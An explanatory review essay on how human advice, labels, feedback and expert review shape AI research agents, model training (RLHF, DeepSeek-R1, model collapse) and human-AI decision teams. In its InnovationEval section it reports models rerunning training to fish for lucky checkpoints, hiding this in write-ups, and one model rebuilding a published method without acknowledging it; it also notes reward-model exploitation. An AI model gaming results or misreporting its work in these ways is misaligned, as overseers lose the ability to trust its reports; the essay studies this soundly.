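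### Advice at chosen points

A cleaner way to measure human input is to keep the AI system fixed and vary the advice it gets. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages, including experiments, to a finished paper. They ran it on ten small machine learning topics under seven schedules of human input. An automated judge scored the papers from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as acceptance.

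| Schedule | Where advice arrived | Valid papers from 10 topics | Accepted, as share of valid papers | Accepted, as share of all 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 25% | 20% |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypothesis, design | 8 | 37.5% | 30% |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final check | 6 | 50% | 30% |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, final check | 10 | 50% | 50% |
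| CoPilot | All six of the points above | 8 | 87.5% | 70% |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 7 | 42.9% | 30% |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 50% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers. This overstates CoPilot's result, because two of its ten runs produced no valid paper. Counting those runs as failures lowers its acceptance rate from 87.5% to 70%, which is still the highest of the seven compared.

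Early and late advice fixed different problems. On one topic, early advice cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system had time to run. Late advice limited the paper's claims to what the experiment had measured, but it could not help runs that had no usable results by then.

One of the fully automatic papers shows what the system missed when it worked alone. The paper was meant to compare ways of doing cross-validation, the part-by-part testing that AutoML programs use to compare models, when there are few cases. The system was to measure how far each method's estimate of a model's accuracy was off. It tested eight methods and recorded an error of exactly zero for all of them, with no variation, which almost certainly means the experiment was broken. One part of the system flagged the identical results, but the run continued. Another part checked that every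 number in the paper matched a logged measurement, and the zeros passed because they were in the log. The finished paper could not show how the methods compared, and it scored 4.

Under the CoPilot schedule, the system received advice to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest of them would fit in the time available, and that the paper claimed only what the logs supported. This time the experiment showed differences among nine methods, and the paper scored 8. The advice helped, but a single line of code that stopped the run whenever all results were identical would also have caught this fault. A person's advantage would be in noticing faults that nobody has written a check for, and one case can't show how often people do that.

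Liu and colleagues used scripted interventions as the "human" input, with no live participants. The comparison therefore measures the effect of good, well-timed advice, but doesn't show whether a person has to give it. A language model might have written the same notes. If whoever wrote the script had already seen the automatic run fail, the advice also benefited from hindsight.

The finding that approval at every step does worse than advice at six points is less certain. Every schedule gave the same advice at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step included the advice at CoPilot's six points and added mostly approvals without advice. Yet its papers averaged 5.19, against 7.27 for CoPilot. Liu and colleagues think the approvals added noise, but it is hard to see why they would lower the average by two points. The difference could also be due to chance, because each schedule ran only once per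 topic. In a separate experiment, keeping the best of three runs raised the fully automatic mode's average from 4.03 to 5.62, which gives some idea of how much the runs vary. The amount of input is also unclear, because the paper's summary table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while its text gives 19 and 29.

### Research without a score to raise

Judgement should matter most where no program can check whether the work is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. This method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, is useful because an agent can't look up the answer and the reviewers have spent months on the same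 question. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running costs and a separate budget for experiments. They did nearly all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the study's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

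The reviewers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on distribution shift had rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours still to go. It concluded that no such detector could exist and spent the remaining time writing a paper to argue this. The personas agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

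Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that people later raised. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the distribution shift paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent's own AI reviewer had already pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not establish that conclusion. The agents mostly responded to such objections by adding caveats, when a good researcher would have thrown out the experiment and designed a better one. If the agents needed a person, they needed one to act on the criticism more than to supply it. This assumes that the AI reviewers are sound judges, but two bad papers aren't enough to show that, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

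*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test that has a score but requires a new idea to raise it. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a post-training technique that would match one in a recent paper they had never seen. The published technique, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by adapting existing methods. Its technique also slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

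Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs in the hope of a lucky result, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result by hand. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, gave up attractive claims when their data didn't support them. The two groups of agents used different models, so this is only suggestive, but agents may have been more tempted to exaggerate when they had a score to beat than when they faced a sceptical reviewer.

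### How much the set-up explains

The fault may have been in the agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. Kirgis and colleagues used a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, and a bug forced it to restart the session 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The agent lost some of its working memory each time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) summarised the study for a wider audience, and one reader replied that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough look like jobs for the scaffold as much as for the model.

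Kirgis and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated the distribution shift task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent improved on the first attempt by finding real data in which a shift had occurred, but otherwise failed in much the same way. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the others had underspent. This makes the OpenClaw bug an unlikely cause of the failures. A scaffold designed for research might still do better, and Kirgis and colleagues put less work into adapting Codex than into OpenClaw.

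Both samples are tiny, with two research questions in one study and a single technique in the other. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have affected how they ran the study.

A bigger problem is that neither study gave a person the same task under the same limits. The original research teams had months and far more computing power. Epoch picked SDPO after it had succeeded, and most ideas for better training fail. A good researcher told to match SDPO with 3,000 chip-hours would probably fail too. In both studies, agents fell short of very good human work, which is a higher standard than the work of the people they would replace.

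GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing its report. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results can't show whether they could have come up with the idea themselves. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Having the idea was not enough for either model to fully match the published result.

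### Judgement in the newest models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. That length has been doubling about every four months. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the estimated length for any given model could be off by more than a factor of two.

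For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continued on tasks with checkable answers, but that the models were weaker on tasks without them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The result on evaluation design is striking, but it would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of METR employees' own first drafts their colleagues find useful.

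Epoch AI has tested models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks.

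Epoch's standard is fairer than acceptance at a leading conference, because Epoch's own staff have to meet it. But an average of 65% doesn't measure how long a person would need to fix the rest, which might be minutes on one task and days on another.

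## Can a system learn without human labels and feedback?

Athanor's agents trained their model without asking anyone for labels, but their main dataset was reasoning written by a stronger model, which had learned from human writing. Human input often reaches models indirectly like this, so a model trained without annotators may still depend on people.

### Four kinds of human input

Reviewers supplied labels when they judged which readmissions a Swiss hospital group could have prevented. A demonstration is a complete answer for the model to imitate, such as a worked solution to a maths problem. In a comparison, an annotator picks the better of two answers, which is usually easier than writing a good one.

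The largest human input is text written by people who never meant to train a model. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of this text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

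### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT, combines all of these except simple labels. Contractors first write prompts and good replies, and the base model learns to imitate them. That model then writes several replies to each new prompt, and annotators rank them.

Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The scores imply a probability that a person prefers reply a to reply b:

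P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

If the reward model scores two replies equally, it gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training minimises the average of −log P over the annotators' choices, where P is the probability the model gave to the reply the annotator chose. If P is 73%, the loss is 0.31. If P is 27%, because the model favoured the other reply by one point, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's by more than in the first case.

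In the last step, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the current model gives the reply, and π₀ is the same probability for the model before this step. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can learn to give odd replies that the reward model scores too highly.

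Even ordinary RLHF automates most of the judging. Annotators judge a limited set of replies, and a reward model trained to imitate them judges the rest. The reward model becomes unreliable if training relies on it for too long. DeepSeek found that its model learned to exploit the reward models, so the company used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage.

### A model in place of the annotators

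A language model can also make the comparisons. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model applies them. The model criticises and rewrites its own replies to harmful requests, then learns from the rewritten versions. A model then decides which of two replies better fits a principle, and these decisions are used to train the reward model. In the original experiments, the model's comparisons replaced human ones for harmlessness, but people still compared replies for helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, and deciding who should choose them is a matter of legitimacy as well as results.

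DeepSeek automated the comparisons for helpfulness too. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of replies four times, with their order shuffled because a judge may favour whichever comes first. The team averaged the four verdicts and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected replies similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long replies.

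Using feedback from DeepSeek-V3 saves the cost of new annotators but still depends on earlier human judgement. DeepSeek-V3 learned what people find helpful from their writing and from its own post-training. If DeepSeek-V3 has a consistent bias, the new model will learn it too.

An AI judge also makes the results harder to interpret. In the training stage that used these comparisons, DeepSeek's score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which another AI model judges the replies. But DeepSeek-V3 made the comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write replies that AI judges rate highly, and measuring how much would require a panel of people.

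### Self-play

A system can learn a game without a human judge because the rules determine who wins. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict moves in human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing itself.

In each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to look ahead. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

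DeepMind also ran something close to the removal test by training the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost to it at Go.

Self-play removed the need for labels, demonstrations, comparisons and even the written record. It still needed the rules of Go, which let a program determine which moves are legal and who has won. No such rules exist for writing a letter of condolence or a discharge plan.

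### Rewards that a program can compute

Mathematics and programming fall in between, because a program can check whether a final number is right or whether code passes its tests, but it can't judge every quality of a proof or a piece of software. DeepSeek used such checks as rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from its base model, with no human demonstrations of reasoning and no reward model.

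For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer earned a reward for being correct and another for putting its reasoning and its result in the required places. The training method then compared each answer's total reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format but only four are correct. Each correct answer then gets an Aᵢ of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every answer's reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

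The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's score. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during the training.

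The model may have seen examples before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek notes that the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model must also get a question right sometimes, because if all 16 of its attempts are wrong, the method has nothing to reinforce. Verifiable rewards replaced human demonstrations and comparisons, but training still depended on text written by people, a set of questions and a reliable way to check the answers.

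### What DeepSeek added back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering general questions. To fix this, DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. The first stage used a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that some of these were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had filtered and corrected.

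The scores after each stage show the effect of the added data. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Version | Training that produced it | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1-Dev1 | Imitating the curated examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
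| R1-Dev2 | Verifiable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| R1-Dev3 | Imitating a much larger set of reasoning and general answers | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Verifiable rewards and reward models together | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

The curated examples made the model much better at following instructions, but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the set. Later stages recovered the AIME score, but R1 remained behind R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and scored 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics contest, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1. The people who corrected the examples helped make the model usable, but probably didn't make it better at solving problems.

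The larger dataset in the third stage needed less new human work than its size would suggest. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek had a partly trained model answer many questions and kept only the correct answers. The other samples came from DeepSeek-V3 or its training data.

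DeepSeek did not report a version in which a model corrected the first few thousand examples, so it is unclear whether they needed human correction. A program handled part of the readability problem by rewarding the model for the share of its words in the right language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

### Training on a model's own text

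All these language models still start from human writing. If a model could learn equally well from text that other models wrote, future training might need no new human writing. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output.

The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token block of the articles, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained on that dataset and produced another, and so on for nine generations.

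The model trained on the original articles had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, where a lower score means better prediction. When later generations were trained without any of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. It starts in the tails of the distribution, meaning the rare events, because every generation sees only a finite sample. Suppose each generation writes M sentences and a certain fact has probability q of appearing in any one of them. The chance that it appears in none is

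(1 − q)ᴹ

If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 sentences, a random sample of 10,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. When that happens, a model that copies the frequencies in the sample gives the fact a probability of zero, and no later generation trained only on the model's output can recover it. Common facts also become more or less frequent by chance, and any that reach zero are lost permanently. In the long run, only one fact remains. A fact that starts with a 1% share has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the only thing the model can produce.

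Real neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly, and they add errors of their own. Later generations in the experiment produced more of the text to which the first model gave a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which probably made matters worse because it looks for likely continuations and so tends to leave out rare ones.

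### Keeping the original data

In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) built on this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, arguing that new text on the internet adds to the old text rather than replacing it, so experiments should let the data accumulate.

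Researchers trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. Performance still declined when the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic text, so a larger dataset was not enough by itself.

They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Let C be the error of the first model, which trains on real data alone. After n generations, the expected errors are

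replacing the data: C × n

accumulating the data: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65 × C

If each new batch of data is added to the earlier batches instead of replacing them, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the training set. Its random error therefore shifts the model 1/i as much as it would if the batch had replaced the earlier data, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. After ten generations, the total squared error is 10 times the first generation's if data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate.

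The reply has limits. Even with accumulated data, the error of a model that generated pictures of faces still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. TinyStories is also an odd choice of "real" data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. So the language experiment shows that a fixed original dataset prevents collapse, but not that the dataset needs to be written by people.

### Why the dispute continues

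Later results seem to contradict each other. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a standard fitting method can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

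Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers define the term, shows that even Shumailov and colleagues' work switches between definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model has avoided collapse if its error stays below some limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data.

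The regression result passes the first test and fails the second. After ten generations of accumulation, the error is 1.55 × C, whereas ten times as much real data would have cut it to about 0.1 × C. The synthetic data did little harm, but the model would have had a lower error without it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar finding, that accumulating synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

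Developers select which synthetic data the next model learns from, but neither side's main experiments include this step. DeepSeek, for example, kept only the answers that its checks marked as correct. This selection adds information that the model didn't have, much as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. Where such a check exists, a model can probably learn a good deal from its own output. Where there is none, as with how people talk or recent events, new facts have to come from outside the model, and people write most of them down. It is less certain how this works in the largest models, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes it as an open research problem.

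### What developers still buy

AI companies still spend heavily on human input. Mercor, an American company founded in 2023, recruits professionals as contractors to produce training data and evaluate models for customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information based on one of Mercor's financial documents. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About $560 million, or 91%, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors.

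Mercor is only one supplier, so total spending is higher. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. In November, Mercor raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier. Foody (2026) announced the deal in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* and said the company's network had more than five million experts. About 30,000 work in a given week, according to a Mercor figure cited in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about these workers.

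Early chatbots depended on thousands of workers who wrote sample replies and rated the models' answers. This made the models good at sounding clever, but not reliable enough for much professional work. They improved faster at programming because a computer could test their code. No such test existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying specialists to write tests for these.

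Specialists write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. On one Mercor project that 凤凰网 describes, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. A model can then use the rubric to grade any number of answers, so specialists set the rules instead of grading each answer themselves. Specialists cost more than crowd workers. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

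A company that pays for human judgement may not get it. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that some people who rate answers for OpenAI had cheated by using AI.

Foody, who runs a company that sells human expertise, writes that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it". His customers' spending is better evidence, because they have a strong incentive to use their own models if those work as well, and so far they have kept buying. But they may be paying for speed or insurance, or because they haven't yet tested the alternative. Some researchers expect simulated workplaces, in which a model practises tasks and software checks the outcome, to replace part of the human feedback, and Mercor itself has bought a company that builds them. A direct test would be to train one model on rubrics written by specialists and another on rubrics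 written by a model, then ask a separate group of specialists to grade both without knowing which was which.

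## When can an expert and a machine together beat either alone?

Specialists who write rubrics put their judgement into a model before anyone uses it. Hospitals, banks and courts more often use experts to accept or overrule the model's recommendations. Psychologists argued about this second arrangement long before machine learning was common, and their dispute explains much of what later experiments found.

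### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts about the person in their head, while in statistical prediction, a clerk enters them into a formula or table based on past cases. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the formula did at least as well in every one, even though many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

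Later studies mostly agreed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled research on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. The formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in many of the others the two were about equally accurate. In a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. Since a formula costs almost nothing to run, there is reason to use one even when it only matches the professional's accuracy.

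A formula has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician may weigh them differently from one day to the next. But the formulas still depended on people. In one early study, the inputs included rather vague impressions that psychiatric staff had formed in their ordinary work. People seem to be good at gathering information but worse at combining it, so an expert could be needed in practice to supply the inputs even where a formula should make the forecast.

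### The broken leg

Meehl allowed that we should overrule a formula in exceptional cases. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his habits, and we then learn that he broke his leg this morning. The formula has no input for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data, but anyone can see that he will probably stay home.

Experts can see exceptions to a formula too often. A nurse who knows that a patient's only carer died last week has good reason to ignore a low readmission score, but one who feels that a patient "doesn't seem ready" may have noticed something real or may be replacing a good forecast with a worse one. To learn how often such exceptions are real, we need to know what happens when experts can see the formula's answer and change it. Comparing clinicians alone with formulas alone doesn't show this.

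### When an override pays

The accuracy of the expert with the machine (HA) follows from the machine's accuracy (A) and what the expert's overrides do to it:

HA = A + (share of cases where an override corrects an error) − (share of cases where an override spoils a right answer)

An expert who catches half of a machine's mistakes and rarely overrules a correct answer can still make the results worse. Suppose the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an expert reviews them all, overruling half of the 100 errors and a tenth of the 900 right answers. The overrides correct 50 answers and spoil 90, which leaves 860 right. To break even, the expert could spoil no more than 50 of the 900 right answers, or 5.6%.

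More generally, if the expert corrects a fraction c of the errors and spoils a fraction s of the right answers, the overrides help when

(1 − A) × c > A × s

In a yes-or-no task, this means more than half of the overrides have to be right. In the example, only 50 out of 140 were. The condition is harder to meet when there are more than two possible answers, because an expert can replace one wrong answer with another.

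An expert who overrules the machine at every disagreement gets the accuracy they would have had alone. To do better than either alone, the expert has to defer to the machine in some disagreements and overrule it in others, and choose correctly often enough.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that sending home a patient who then dies is ten times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Overruling the machine to admit patients then does more good than harm if more than one in 11 of these overrides is right. If all 140 overrides in the example were of this kind, the doctor's review would be well worthwhile, even though it lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%.

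### How much the mistakes overlap

An expert can't correct an error that they would have made too. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a standard formula for this overlap. If the machine's error rate is e and the expert's is f, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases that both get wrong is

e × f + ρ × √[e(1 − e) × f(1 − f)]

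Suppose the machine is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and the expert, working alone, in 800. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both are wrong in only 20 cases, so the expert is right in 80 of the 100 cases the machine gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, both are wrong in 80 cases and the expert can correct at most 20. The two then disagree in 140 cases, and the machine is right in 120 of those. Even someone who always knew which of them to believe would get only 920 right, compared with 980 if the errors were independent.

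Nobody chooses perfectly between two answers, so a gain also requires that at least one side is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues prove that once the two sides' errors are correlated above a certain threshold, no rule for combining their answers and confidence levels can beat the better side alone. Their simple formula for that threshold holds only when both sides are barely better than guessing, so it is of little use to a hospital pairing a good doctor with a good model. The proof also doesn't cover discussion, in which a person and an AI may arrive at an answer neither had at the start.

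### Deferral

A deferral rule sends some cases to the machine and the rest to the expert, who decides them alone. The rule is usually based on the machine's confidence. Suppose the machine from the first example is confident about 800 cases, of which it gets 780 right, and unsure about 200, of which it gets 120 right. If the expert decides those 200 instead and gets 150 right, the total is 930 correct, compared with 900 for the machine alone and 860 for the expert who reviewed everything.

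The expert can be less accurate than the machine on average and still help, as long as they are right more than 60% of the time on the cases they receive, since that is the machine's accuracy on those cases. Deferral also keeps the expert away from cases where a review is likely to do harm. The 800 confident answers contain only 20 errors, so even an expert who corrected all of them would have to spoil fewer than 20 of the 780 right answers to improve the results. The expert also reviews 200 cases instead of 1,000, and can spend longer on each.

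Deferral fails when the machine is confident and wrong. The pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low-risk could have kept those patients away from the doctors who understood the danger. A deferral rule also can't detect a broken leg that isn't in its data. Having the expert review every case works better if such errors are common and the expert can spot them without raising too many false alarms. A hospital could combine the methods by sending uncertain cases to a nurse and letting the nurse take over any other case for a reason on a short list, such as the loss of a carer.

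In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a method that needs no confidence scores. A person and a machine decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Suppose again that the machine is right 90% of the time and each person 80%, and that all their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the first person and the machine are both right in 720 and disagree in 260. The second person gets 208 of those 260 right, so the method gets 928 right in total.

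But the machine alone would have got 180 of the 260 right, so the second person improves on that only if they are right in more than 69% of the disagreements. Two doctors with the same training may well make the same mistakes, which could keep the second below 69%. Berger and colleagues found that their method was more accurate than majority votes among people and needed fewer human decisions. That is a good reason to use the method instead of a panel of people, but not a reason to prefer it to the AI alone.

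### What 106 experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If people alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that people with AI average 65.

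On average across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Part of this shortfall may come from the method. Each experiment measures people and AI with some random error, and the higher of the two scores tends to overstate true performance, so the combination is compared with a standard that is slightly too high.

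The results varied widely around this average, and differed most according to whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the reversal. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the researchers used the same interface and recruited from the same pool of people.

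| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

On the birds, the AI alone made 27 errors in every 100 cases and the combination made 10. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27, and more if they also spoiled some right answers. On the reviews, they spoiled four more answers than they corrected. Working alone, they had barely beaten chance on the reviews, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

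Thomas Malone, one of the three, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that someone who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This skill would matter a great deal, because the person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems. His explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Another possible explanation is that people give their own opinion about the same weight on every task, which does little harm when they are good at the task and a lot when they are not. If people can't tell when the AI is right, they need better information about it, but if they overrate themselves, telling them their own accuracy might be enough.

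The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. Only 34 comparisons involved creating something, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but chance would not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two.

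That suggests dividing decisions up as well, but only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older systems that only classify or predict. People might work more productively with language models, which can explain their output, answer questions and redraft. The same three researchers returned to the subject in October 2026 with *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents searched for studies of generative AI, read them and extracted the numbers. The agents will add new studies as they come out.

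| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Mostly older, non-generative AI | Generative AI only |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
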